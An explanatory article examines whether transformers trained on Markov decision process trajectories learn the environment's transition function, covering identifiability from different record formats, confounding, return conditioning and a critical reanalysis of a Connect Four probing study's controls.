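# Do transformers trained on Markov decision process trajectories learn the environment's transition function?

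## Markov decision processes, trajectories and next-token training

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in an environment. MDPs were first developed in operations research in the 1950s and later became the standard way to describe tasks in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from the results of their own actions. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, which matters little here, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action.

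A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's language models. Researchers can train one on records of an agent moving through an MDP, such as a maze, a board game or a city's streets, and it will often predict the records well without being given the rules. It may have learned the transition function or only which symbols tend to follow which, since both can produce much the same predictions on ordinary records.

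### A grid with nine cells

```
1   2   3
4   5 | 6
7   8   9
```

The states of this small MDP are the nine cells, and the bar between 5 and 6 is a wall. The agent's four actions, N, E, S and W, each move it one cell in that direction. If the wall or the edge of the grid is in the way, the agent stays where it is. The Python library emdp, which is used to build such grids, takes the same rule for edges from Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook.

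The transition function P(s'|s,a) gives the probability of reaching state s' after taking action a in state s. Here P(2|5,N) = 1, and P(5|5,E) = 1 because of the wall. With nine cells and four actions, the whole function fits in a table with 36 rows, one for each state-action pair. On a slippery floor, the row for (5, N) might hold 0.8 for cell 2 and 0.2 for cell 5, but the table would still have 36 rows. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current cell and the action, so how the agent got to cell 5 makes no difference to where N takes it.

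A policy, written π(a|s), is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. Suppose this agent tosses a coin in every cell and goes E or S. It starts in cell 1 and the coin gives E, S, E, S, E. The agent moves to 2, then to 5, bumps into the wall and stays in 5, then moves to 8 and finally to 9. The record of such a run is a trajectory, and there are three common ways to write it down:

- actions only: E S E S E
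- states only: 1 2 5 5 8 9
- both interleaved: 1 E 2 S 5 E 5 S 8 E 9

The bump appears only in the last two formats, which suggests that the formats differ in what even a perfect learner could recover from them. In all three, though, every trajectory depends on both the agent's policy and the environment's transition function.

### Training on the next token

A transformer treats each symbol in a trajectory as a token, an entry in a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with a vector and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention computes a set of weights for every position over that position and earlier ones, then mixes their vectors according to those weights, while a mask blocks later positions. A small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. The vectors produced by these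 steps are called activations. After the last layer, the network converts the activation at each position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. These probabilities are its prediction of the next token.

Training compares that prediction with the token that actually came next. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct token. After "1 E 2 S 5 E" the correct token is 5. A network that gives it probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 0.95 has a loss of 0.05. The loss has no term for the map or its walls. An optimiser averages the loss over many positions and trajectories, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many thousands of times.

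On interleaved records this one procedure sets two different tasks. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, splits the joint prediction with the chain rule of probability. With h for the history up to the present, and with states in place of Zhu's more general observations, it reads

p(a, s' | h) = π(a | h) · p(s' | h, a).

The network learns the policy at positions where an action comes next, and the dynamics where a state comes next. For the coin-tossing agent, the network's loss on actions can't fall below 0.69, however well it models the grid. If the next state is written before the action, the same training teaches the network to infer which action caused the change. Zhu warns that predicting plausible sequences doesn't necessarily mean predicting correctly what an action would do.

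In another variant, the network receives only the starting state and the actions, and has to predict each later state without reading the intermediate ones. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, 2026) compares this with interleaved training on identical paths. With interleaved training the network can read the current cell from its input, but when the states are hidden it has to infer the cell.

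### Dynamics by design, or as a by-product

Some transformers learn dynamics because their designers train them to predict them. Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret (2022), in *Transformers Are Sample-Efficient World Models*, built one for IRIS, an agent that plays Atari video games. An encoder turns each frame into a small number of tokens. The transformer reads alternating frame and action tokens and is trained to predict the next frame's tokens, the reward and whether the game has ended. The agent collects about two hours of real play, and its policy learns entirely from the transformer's predictions. "World model" here means a model of the dynamics, and researchers don't have to search for evidence of one because the transformer is explicitly trained as one.

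A network that reads and predicts only actions is never trained to output a state, let alone the outcome of an action the agent didn't take. If it represents the grid, that is because doing so helped it predict actions. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn…* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) calls a world model inside a network "emergent" if no simple function can compute it from the network's output. By that definition, a representation of the next cell is not emergent in a network trained to output the next cell. The paper uses "world model" to mean a model of states alone and leaves the effects of actions to later work. A good deal of confusion comes from readers who assume the term means the same thing as it does in IRIS.

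### Four claims that often run together

Saying that a network "has learned a model of its environment" can mean that it tracks the current state, correctly predicts the next state for state-action pairs it has seen, contains an internal operation that maps one state to the next, or predicts outcomes for pairs it has never seen. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others.

**State tracking** means working out from the history where the agent is now. The simplest alternative explanation for accurate predictions is action statistics, or how often each action follows the recent tokens. If an agent sweeps back and forth, E E W W E E W W, a network can predict its actions perfectly by counting to two, without representing any cell. In interleaved records, the network can instead read the current cell from the last state token. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore call a world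 model "learned" only if an equally simple function could not have read it from the input.

A network can track the state without applying the transition function one step at a time. On an open grid with no edges, the agent's column is its starting column plus the number of Es minus the number of Ws, and a network could compute that sum over the whole history at once. Transformers' limited depth favours such methods, since a network with six layers can't use a separate layer for each of a thousand moves. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proved that two layers are enough to follow an agent along a line of cells with a barrier at each end, whatever the number of cells or moves. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) studied models that track shuffled objects and found networks that combine neighbouring actions into larger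 and larger blocks, with no sign of step-by-step simulation. Such shortcuts can be exact, but *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) notes that the learned ones tend to work at the lengths seen in training and fail at longer ones.

**Correct prediction on seen pairs** means outputting 5 after "5 E" when the training data contained that pair. A stored table could also explain this success. On interleaved records of the grid, a program that counts what followed each pair of tokens would quickly fill in its 36 rows and then make no mistakes.

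A table that is right for all 36 cell-action pairs is the transition function of this grid, because the function consists only of those rows. Whether a program with this table has learned or memorised the environment therefore can't be answered until someone names a test that would distinguish the two. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg seem to take the opposite view when they deny that a lookup table which perfectly predicts tic-tac-toe boards is a "model" of the game, but their table has sequences of moves as its keys. On the grid, a table keyed by action sequences needs 4^10, or 1,048,576, rows to cover every run of ten actions from one starting cell, and has no row for a run of eleven. The table of pairs has 36 rows and works for runs of any length. Testing on longer runs can thus distinguish these two tables, and testing on withheld pairs can distinguish an incomplete table of pairs from a rule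 that fills the gaps.

**An internal transition operation** is a claim about mechanism. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, state the condition exactly for models that predict in terms of their own internal vectors. Let f(s, a) be the true next state, r(s) the vector that stands for state s inside the network, and g the network's own update (the letter is changed here from their notation). Then for every state and action

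g(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)),

and different states must have different vectors. In the grid, applying the network's version of N to its vector for cell 5 has to give its vector for cell 2, the same one that it would have formed on arriving in cell 2 by any other route. If that holds, the network can chain the operation and look several moves ahead. A stored table need not satisfy it: the network may produce the correct output token for each pair without ever forming a vector that could serve as the starting point of the next step. Nor does training on dynamics guarantee it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three systems built to predict dynamics on simple tasks such as swinging up a pendulum, and none met the condition, though some of them earned high rewards.

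**Prediction for unseen pairs** needs a held-out transition, a state-action pair whose outcome the experimenter keeps out of training. If (5, N) is held out, the data still show that S leads from 2 to 5 and that N undoes S wherever S wasn't blocked, so a learner that has learned this relation can infer that N leads from 5 back to 2. A table of seen pairs can't make this prediction because it has no entry for (5, N). Choosing the most common outcome of N might still give the right answer by chance, so scores on held-out pairs need a chance baseline.

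The choice of withheld pairs also matters. If both (5, E) and (6, W) are withheld, the data contains no evidence of the wall, so a wrong answer there is not the network's fault. Detkov and Thomson withhold only transitions whose outcomes can be inferred from the seen transitions and a regularity of the environment. The gap between scores on seen and withheld pairs can be very large. In one experiment in *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026), every network scored at least 0.977 out of 1 on seen pairs and at most 0.007 on withheld ones.

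### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small model, often a linear classifier, trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations. The experimenter freezes the network, runs it on many trajectories, and fits the probe to predict the true cell at each step from the activations. If the probe succeeds on fresh trajectories, the activations contain information about the cell. This doesn't show how much the network contributed, because Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that probes can extract a good deal even from random features. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a control in which the probe has to learn a label assigned at random to each word. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, and only the 26-point difference is evidence about the network.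 A failed probe is also only weak evidence that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form the probe can't read.

Probing for the transition function takes more care. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, a 2026 study of agents with memory, trains a decoder to predict the next state from the agent's memory and the chosen action, and compares it with a baseline that ignores the memory. This comparison shows whether the memory holds something the prediction needs. But a decoder that receives the current cell and the action can learn the 36 rows by itself, in which case the transition function is in the decoder. Probes for the state, meanwhile, don't detect bad dynamics. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider took a perfect encoding of the state and added noise only to the transitions, their probes still read the state perfectly.

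In an intervention, the experimenter changes a network's activations to test whether its output changes as predicted. For example, a network might read a starting cell and a list of actions and output the final cell. From cell 1, the actions E N E lead to cell 3 (the N runs into the edge), while E S E lead to cell 5 because of the wall. The experimenter runs the network on both lists, copies some activations from the first run into the second, and checks whether the output moves from 5 towards 3. Li, Guo and Andreas score such a copy by how far it shifts the log-probabilities of the two answers, with 0 for no effect and 1 for a complete switch. A high score shows that the network uses the copied activations, which a probe cannot show.

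A successful edit to a network's internal representation of the state doesn't show how the network uses that representation. Yang (2026), in *A Calibrated Test of Internal Action Maps*, cautions that the network might never produce the edited activation by itself, so a successful edit needn't correspond to any step in its normal computation. A network that works out the current cell and then looks up the answer in a stored table would also respond correctly to the edit. A successful edit is therefore strong evidence that the network doesn't rely on action statistics alone, but very weak evidence that it doesn't use a stored table.

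## What trajectory data can reveal about the transition function

No network, however large, can learn facts about an environment that are missing from its training data. A perfect predictor gives every next token its true probability given the tokens before it, and no network can reach a lower average loss. If two environments with different transition functions produce each possible record with the same probability, they share a perfect predictor, so training can't favour one over the other. Statisticians then say the transition function isn't identifiable from those records.

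### States only

When a record lists only states, the best prediction of the next state averages over the actions that the agent might have taken:

P_π(s'|s) = Σ_a π(a|s) P(s'|s,a).

Quite different environments can have the same policy-averaged transition. Suppose an agent is in the middle cell of a three-cell corridor, and a move that fails leaves it there.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
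| Agent chooses right | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Right succeeds | 0.8 | 1 |
| Agent chooses left | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Left succeeds | 0.8 | 2/3 |
| Next state: right-hand cell | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |
| Next state: left-hand cell | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 |
| Next state: same cell | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In both world A and world B, a perfect predictor assigns probability 0.4 to the agent moving right, 0.4 to moving left and 0.2 to staying put. But the action "right" succeeds with probability 0.8 in one world and 1 in the other, and no number of these records, which omit the actions, can show which world produced them. Other worlds fit the same records. Even if "right" never moves the agent left and "left" never moves it right, any policy that chooses "right" between 40% and 60% of the time would produce the same predictions in some world.

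*Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) proves the general result for records of a single demonstrator. Schur gives the example of a video in which a television keeps changing channel. Someone could be using a remote control, or the set could be broken. Schur proposes to record several agents and label each trajectory with the agent that produced it. Suppose a second agent in world A chooses right 80% of the time. It moves right with probability 0.64, moves left with probability 0.16 and stays with probability 0.2. World B can't produce these numbers, because an agent there that moves right 64% of the time must choose left the other 36%, and would then move left with probability 0.24. Given the assumption about directions, only world A fits both agents' records.

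Without that assumption, the remedy has a strict requirement. For two actions, Schur's diversity condition amounts to having one agent that always takes the first action and another that always takes the second. Even then, the learner recovers the actions without their names, and needs a few labelled examples to find out which one is "left".

Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, gives a lower bound on the extra loss of a predictor that doesn't see the action. When the predictor is asked about specific actions, its loss exceeds that of the true probabilities by at least the mutual information between action and outcome, which measures how much the action tells you about what follows. In world A, with both actions asked about equally often, this minimum is 0.8 × ln 2, or about 0.55.

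The transition function is easier to infer in deterministic environments. In the nine-cell grid, a 5 followed by a 2 shows that some action leads from 5 to 2. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (Lachapelle, 2025) gives conditions under which a learner can recover the actions, up to their names, from pairs of successive states in a deterministic environment. One condition is that different actions always have different results. The grid violates this condition in cell 3, where N and E both leave the agent in place.

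### Actions only

Suppose an agent on an open grid chooses N, E, S and W with equal probability in every cell. Each action is then independent of everything before it, so the best possible predictor assigns 0.25 to each direction, for a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Tracking the agent's cell, even perfectly, would not lower this loss, so training does not reward it.

Adding walls doesn't by itself change this. If the agent bumps into them and keeps choosing at random, its actions contain no information about the walls. The same is true of the coin-tossing agent.

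Walls matter when they affect the agent's choices. Suppose that the agent in the nine-cell grid never bumps into a wall and chooses among the available moves with equal probability. It has two options in cells 1, 3, 6, 7 and 9, and three in the others. Over a long walk, a predictor that ignores the history has an average loss of 1.38, and one that always identifies the correct cell has a loss of 0.91. A predictor can close this gap by tracking position, and can close part of it using action statistics alone. For example, two Es in a row always put this agent against the right-hand edge, so a third E never follows. Goals have a similar effect, because the agent's next action then depends on its position relative to the goal.

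Such records give only indirect evidence about the transition function. They contain no cell names, so a learner can at best recover the map up to a relabelling of its cells. They also don't show what a bump does, since this agent never bumps. The agent's choices carry information about transitions only if it takes transitions into account, which an agent that cares only about its immediate reward needn't do (a theorem on such myopic agents comes later).

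### States and actions together

Interleaved records with complete states identify P(s'|s,a) for each state-action pair that occurs in them, because a perfect predictor has to output that distribution after the pair. The coin-tossing agent eventually visits all nine cells but never chooses N or W, so its records cover only 18 of the 36 pairs, however long they get. A deterministic expert that always walks 1 E 2 S 5 S 8 E 9 covers four. For the other 32, every predicted next-state distribution gives the same training loss.

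Such an expert also makes the action tokens redundant. If it always takes the same action in a given state, the state alone determines what comes next. Lachapelle points out that a model can then ignore the action and still make no errors. A network trained on this expert's trajectories could output 8 after "5 S" without learning anything about S, and might well output 8 after "5 N" too.

*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in several kinds of model that predict how simulated scenes change. In one training task, the agent has to push a block to a target, so when it is far from the block, it nearly always moves towards the block. The researchers held the state fixed, swapped in other actions, and measured how much each prediction changed. Predictions changed less in regions where the goal had tightly constrained the recorded behaviour.

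As they note, a small response isn't necessarily wrong, so they also set the models new goals that required familiar positions and familiar actions in rare combinations. To rule out failures of vision, they gave some models the true state directly. Those models planned about as well as before, or better, when the new goal needed only free movement. When it needed contact with objects, the models did consistently worse, and their prediction errors often grew by a factor of ten to a thousand. A plausible reason is that an action does much the same thing everywhere in free movement but not during contact, so a model that has learned this regularity can use it to fill gaps in its data only for free movement.

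Demonstrations also mostly show successes. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a robot world model (here, one that predicts video of the results of actions) that showed a robot lifting a milk carton cleanly, although the recorded attempt had failed. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to correct such errors by broadening the training data. They altered the actions partway through successful demonstrations, executed the altered versions and trained on the results. The share of 484 test failures that the model scored as successes fell from 80% to between 30% and 43% across four training runs.

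In the run that reached 30%, the share of real successes scored as failures also rose, from 31% to 38%, so part of the gain came from the model predicting failure more often overall. The rest seems to be a real improvement in telling successes from failures, because the probability that the model ranked a random success above a random failure rose from about 0.50 (chance level) to 0.74.

### When the agent knew more than the records show

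Data that cover every action may still not reveal the transition function if the agent acted on information that the records omit. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The records show only which box the expert opened and what was in it, so half of them read "box 1, prize" and half "box 2, prize". A perfect predictor of these records gives the prize probability 1 after either action, but someone who doesn't know where the prize is has only a 1/2 chance of finding it.

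In the notation of causal inference, the first number is P(prize | a) and the second is P(prize | do(a)), where do(a) means that someone sets the action from outside. The location of the prize is a confounder, a hidden variable that affects both the action and the outcome. The records would look the same if both boxes always held a prize, so more records can't distinguish the two cases. Yu proves that actions never taken and hidden confounders are separate obstacles, and that removing one does not remove the other. In a driving example from *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025), the confounder is a hazard that the records omit. It makes the expert brake and also switches on the brake light, so an imitator can mistake the light for a reason to brake.

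The problem gets worse when a model acts on its own predictions and reads its actions back as input. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, a slot machine has five arms, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The recorded expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. An imitator that doesn't know which arm is best starts with a probability of 0.2 for each. Suppose it pulls arm 3 at random and then treats the pull as if the expert had made it. The probability that arm 3 is best jumps to 0.6 before any payout, and if the pull pays nothing, it drops only to 0.33, still above 0.2. If the imitator instead treats the pull as an intervention, the same loss lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.08. In two of three sample runs of 20 pulls, the imitator that conditioned on its own actions settled on a wrong arm. The one that treated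 them as interventions ended up mostly on the best arm in all three.

None of this affects interleaved records that include everything the agent acted on, because conditioning on an action then gives the same prediction as intervening to set it. Most gridworld data is safe for this reason, but actions-only records from a slippery grid are not. Suppose the recorded agent moves east (E) from cell 1 to cell 2 and then turns south, and each step fails with probability 0.2. In its records, a second E means that the first one failed. But if a network generates the second E itself, that E is no evidence about whether the first failed. The agent is probably already in cell 2, and the second E will probably carry it to cell 3, while the network goes on predicting actions for an agent in cell 1 or 2.

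Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy they call counterfactual teaching. The network acts during training, and at each step an expert who knows the hidden facts supplies the action it would have taken. The loss depends on the probability the network gave to the expert's action, but the network's own action goes into the history. The method doesn't work with a fixed set of recordings, a case they left open, because once the network's action differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, proved that a model doesn't need the expert if it retrains repeatedly on its own actions and their real consequences, but this requires access to the environment.

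Later work hasn't removed the need for an extra ingredient of this kind. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) warns that transition models learned directly from confounded records can misjudge what a new policy would do, and aims to construct a substitute MDP that can be identified from the data. Yu describes a family of two-action environments in which any learner limited to recordings must do badly in at least one environment, while a single well-chosen experiment is enough to find the best action.

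### Conditioning on a high return

Some transformers also take the return, the total reward still to come, as input. The best known is the Decision Transformer from 2021, which learns to predict actions from past states, actions and returns. To use it, one enters a high return and takes the actions it predicts. This is reasonable in a deterministic environment, but in a stochastic one, trajectories with high returns contain a disproportionate number of lucky outcomes.

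Suppose that in world A of the corridor the agent earns 1 if its next move takes it to the right-hand cell, and 0 otherwise. In the records with a return of 1, going right worked every time. A network that reads the return before predicting the next state will therefore give "right" a success probability of 1, when the true figure is 0.8. In general, by Bayes' rule,

P(s'|s,a,R) = P(s'|s,a) · P(R|s,a,s') / P(R|s,a),

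so conditioning on R inflates the probability of every next state that made R more likely.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows how this affects choices. Its data comes from an agent that picks each of three actions equally often. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5 because its losses are large, and the third is a gamble that never gives exactly 1. Among trajectories with a return of 1, two-thirds used the first action and one-third used the second. A network that imitates those trajectories gets an average return of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17, although always choosing the first action would give 1. More data would only make the network match these proportions more closely.

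"You Can't Count on Luck" proves that conditioning a policy on an outcome reliably produces that outcome only if the outcome carries no information about the environment's chance events. Its method, ESPER, sorts trajectories into groups so that knowing a trajectory's group doesn't help a second network predict the next state. It then replaces each trajectory's return with its group's average, so that lucky and unlucky gambles get the same label. ESPER scored 1.0 on a gambling task, against −0.02 for the Decision Transformer, and 0.81 against 0.57 on a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048. ESPER needs a decent model of the dynamics, so it can correct for bad transition estimates only when good ones can be learned.

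The effect on behaviour is milder than the gambling case suggests. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proved that if every run either succeeds or fails, exact imitation of the successful runs never lowers the success rate. The improvement may be tiny, though. With two arms that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and an agent that picks evenly, imitating the successes closes 1% of the gap to the better arm. Russo's result is compatible with the gambling case, where conditioning on a return of 1 raises the chance of getting exactly 1 from 0.5 to 0.83 but ignores how bad the other outcomes are. Russo's guarantee also covers only the policy. The transitions in the successful runs remain a biased sample because they partly reflect luck, which the imitator can't copy.

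*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that a high return in a game may only mean that the opponent was weak. An earlier fix conditions on the worst-case return instead, but that return is accurate only when transitions are deterministic.

Conditioning on the return also makes a network's choices depend on the recorded agent's later mistakes, as Douglas and colleagues show with a card game. The player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses. If the recorded players choose at random, only a third of the winning games begin with a diamond, because most players who begin that way choose a heart later. A network conditioned on winning therefore begins with a heart two-thirds of the time, even though it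 would win every time after beginning with a diamond. Retraining the network on its own games gradually corrects this, raising the share of diamond openings from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5.

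## Probing a Connect Four model for the players' move values

By 2024, several probing studies had found that transformers trained on game transcripts track the current board. In *Transformers Learn Transition Dynamics when Trained to Predict Markov Decision Processes*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2024) wanted to go further and find the parameters of the process that generates the data. They trained networks on Connect Four games and concluded that the networks represent the transition function. But they had trained their probes to read how good each move looked to the player about to make it, which is different from the transition function.

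In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping discs into an upright board with seven columns and six rows. Each disc falls to the lowest free cell of its column, and the first player to get four in a row wins. In MDP terms, the states are the possible boards and the actions are the columns. Apart from the alternating colours and the end of the game, the transition function is the rule for where a disc lands.

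### Two million games and twelve networks

Half of the games came from players trained by deep Q-learning. The Q-value Q(s,a) is an estimate of the total reward that a player can expect after taking action a in state s and then playing on. A small neural network reads the board and outputs one Q-value per column. After each move, training adjusts the estimate towards

r + γ max_a' Q(s',a'),

where r is the reward just received, s' is the player's next state and γ is a discount on later rewards. These players chose the column with the highest Q-value 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. Nine pairs of them played a million games each while they learned, and Chen and colleagues kept the last 111,000 or so from each pair.

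The other million games came from players that used Monte Carlo tree search. Before every move, such a player simulates 100 continuations of the game, records how often each column leads to a win, and picks the column with the highest win rate. These win rates, which lie between 0 and 1, are the search values. For both kinds of player, the researchers stored all seven values at every step and entered 0 for any full column.

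They wrote each game in two formats, as a list of columns and as a list of the coordinates of successive discs. They call the coordinates "states", though a coordinate describes only the latest disc and a state is the whole board. The two formats carry the same information, because every game starts from an empty board and a reader can work out each disc's row by counting the discs already in its column.

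For each combination of player and format, the researchers trained three GPTs (next-token transformers), twelve networks in all, each with eight layers and activations of 512 numbers. The training data contained no Q-values or win rates. They then froze the networks, picked one random step per game and recorded the activations used to predict the next move. They fitted a linear probe and a non-linear probe with one hidden layer to the activations after every layer, training each probe to output the seven move values. As a control, they fitted the same probes to random vectors.

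### The probe errors

The first measure is the mean squared error on the move values. Q-values have no fixed range, so the two halves of this table are on different scales.

| Players, format | Probe | Layer 1 | Best layer | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, coordinates | linear | 528.6 | 466.1 | 1306.6 |
| Q-learning, coordinates | non-linear | 514.0 | 327.2 | 1224.5 |
| Q-learning, columns | linear | 496.2 | 461.4 | 1306.6 |
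| Q-learning, columns | non-linear | 493.5 | 340.8 | 1224.5 |
| Tree search, coordinates | linear | 0.0419 | 0.0269 | 1.4103 |
| Tree search, coordinates | non-linear | 0.0411 | 0.0189 | 1.4259 |
| Tree search, columns | linear | 0.0420 | 0.0261 | 1.4103 |
| Tree search, columns | non-linear | 0.0416 | 0.0195 | 1.4259 |

Every probe beats the control, which uses random vectors, by a wide margin, and Chen and colleagues base their conclusion largely on this. The margin is much less impressive given that the control's error of 1.41 is worse than a probe could get by ignoring its input. For values between 0 and 1, always predicting the average gives a mean squared error of at most 0.25, and always predicting 0 gives at most 1.

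This could be because the tables add up the errors of the seven columns instead of averaging them. The limit for a constant guess would then be 1.75, and 1.41 would be roughly the error from always answering 0 if the win rates were typically around 0.45. That would make sense for the linear probe because its published formula has no intercept, so it can't learn to output the average win rate from random numbers that average zero. A real network's activations usually have a non-zero mean, which a probe can use as a substitute intercept. On either reading, a probe could beat this control by a lot without any information about the game.

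Layer 1 is a better reference point. From there to the best layer, the non-linear probes' error falls by a bit more than half for the search values and by about a third for the Q-values. The linear probes' error falls by 36% to 38% for the search values but only 7% to 12% for the Q-values. Information useful for predicting these values does seem to become easier to extract deeper in the network.

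The second measure is how often the probe's highest-valued column differs from the true one, and it moves in the opposite direction:

| Players, format | Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 8 | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, coordinates | linear | 38.9% | 47.4% | 82.6% |
| Q-learning, coordinates | non-linear | 34.9% | 45.5% | 57.0% |
| Q-learning, columns | linear | 34.9% | 43.4% | 82.6% |
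| Q-learning, columns | non-linear | 30.1% | 40.4% | 57.0% |
| Tree search, coordinates | linear | 3.46% | 9.6% | 81.8% |
| Tree search, coordinates | non-linear | 3.46% | 4.4% | 82.8% |
| Tree search, columns | linear | 3.46% | 6.8% | 81.8% |
| Tree search, columns | non-linear | 3.46% | 3.9% | 82.8% |

In all eight rows, the error is lowest at layer 1 and mostly rises with depth. If deeper layers got better at representing which move is best, one would expect the error to fall.

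The four entries of 3.46% are even stranger, because two formats, two kinds of probe and three separately trained networks per format all gave the same figure, with a reported spread of one part in ten million. The paper doesn't discuss this, but judging from the tables, the most likely explanation is that these probes always chose the same column, which had the highest recorded value in 96.54% of the sampled positions. That would also explain why the error rises later, since a probe that starts to respond to the position will sometimes choose another column when the usual one is right, even as its squared error improves.

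If the steps were sampled evenly, though, a constant answer should be wrong at least 14% of the time, not 3.46%. A column holds six discs and a game lasts at least seven moves, so no single column can account for more than six-sevenths of the moves in a game, and the search players always play their highest-valued column. The error may be lower because many positions had ties that the scoring code always settled in favour of the same column, or because the sampled steps came mostly from early in the games. A probe that used only the move number could also get below 14%, but only if nearly all the games were alike. Whatever the reason, the 3.46% figure is not evidence that the networks represent which move is best.

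Chen and colleagues point out that their probes are trained to minimise squared error, so a probe can have a low error and still get the best move wrong. For example, if the true values for the first two columns are 0.9 and 0.7, a probe that predicts 0.7 and 0.8 is close on both but ranks them in the wrong order. They suggest a score that compares the whole ranking of the seven columns, but leave it to future work. That score would also need a constant baseline for comparison.

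### From move values to transitions

Even if better controls confirmed that the networks represent the players' move values accurately, that would not by itself show that they represent P(s'|s,a). The values are policy variables. Q-learning and search players both choose moves directly based on them, so representing the values would help a network trained to predict those choices.

Chen and colleagues argue that a network that captures the move values accurately also captures the transition function, because Connect Four's transitions are deterministic. Once a player chooses a column, the next board is certain, so all the randomness in a game comes from the players.

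The premise is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. If you already know where discs land, you can use the players' choice probabilities to calculate how likely each next board is (the policy-averaged transition), but you can't use them to work out where discs land. Because the game is deterministic, each row of the transition table has a single 1, and learning the transition function means learning where that 1 goes.

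If discs in Connect Four floated up to the highest free cell, every game would be an ordinary game turned upside down. After any sequence of columns, each column would have the same value as in the ordinary game, so the same players would make the same choices. A perfect probe for move values would get the same score in both versions, even though a disc played in an empty column lands in row 1 in the ordinary game and row 6 in the upside-down one.

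Values don't determine the transition function even up to a renaming of cells, so the problem remains even if the floating game is considered the ordinary one with its cells renamed. On the nine-cell grid, each of the 36 rows of the transition function contains nine probabilities that sum to 1, so there are 36 × 8 = 288 unknowns. If you know the rewards, the value of every cell and the exact Q-value of all 36 state-action pairs, you have only one equation per row, or 36 in total. Knowing that the grid is deterministic rules out most of the remaining possibilities, but you still can't tell apart two next cells that have the same value. In Connect Four, huge numbers of boards are equally good for the player to move.

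*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) shows how much information about values is enough to determine the transition function. It calls two models of an environment value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if both models give the same result when used to update those values by one step. As the sets grow, fewer models are equivalent to the true environment. With known rewards, the true transition function is guaranteed to be the only one left once there are as many independent policies as actions and as many independent value functions as states. That means four policies and nine value functions for the small grid, and seven policies and trillions of value functions for Connect Four. Grimm and colleagues consider it an advantage that several models can qualify for smaller sets, because an agent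 with limited capacity can plan well with a model that leaves out whatever doesn't affect its values. This also makes good values weak evidence of a complete model.

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind transformer trained both to write out the next board when given a board and a move, and to list the legal moves with their values. In chess, it wrote the next position correctly 99.6% of the time, even on randomly generated boards unlike those in real games. For Hex, a game in which players place stones to connect opposite sides of a board, the team had not trained it adequately on the next-board task and used a conventional game engine for transitions instead. Using only its values to choose moves in Hex, the model still rated 713 points above a basic tree search on the team's internal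 scale. The network may have represented the rule for placing a stone in some form that nobody measured, but it produced good values without a usable transition function.

The equivalence argument can be read more charitably by treating the opponent as part of the environment, so that the next state is the board after the opponent has replied. Chen and colleagues train their Q-learning players this way, with each stored experience running from one of a player's turns to the next. Under this definition, the opponent's policy is part of the transition function, so a network that represented the opponent's move values would represent part of P(s'|s,a). But the argument assumes that transitions are deterministic, and here they are not, because the opponent moves at random 10% of the time. The network would also still have to represent the rule for where discs land.

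### Comparisons that could have settled what the probes read

The most basic missing control is a baseline that always predicts the same value. Belinkov's survey already listed it in 2021 as the majority baseline, along with probes on randomised networks and models trained directly on the raw input. For continuous targets, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider give a probe the true state but shuffle the targets, so about the best it can do on new data is predict the average. On the search values, such a control would probably have had an error close to 0.042, the error at layer 1.

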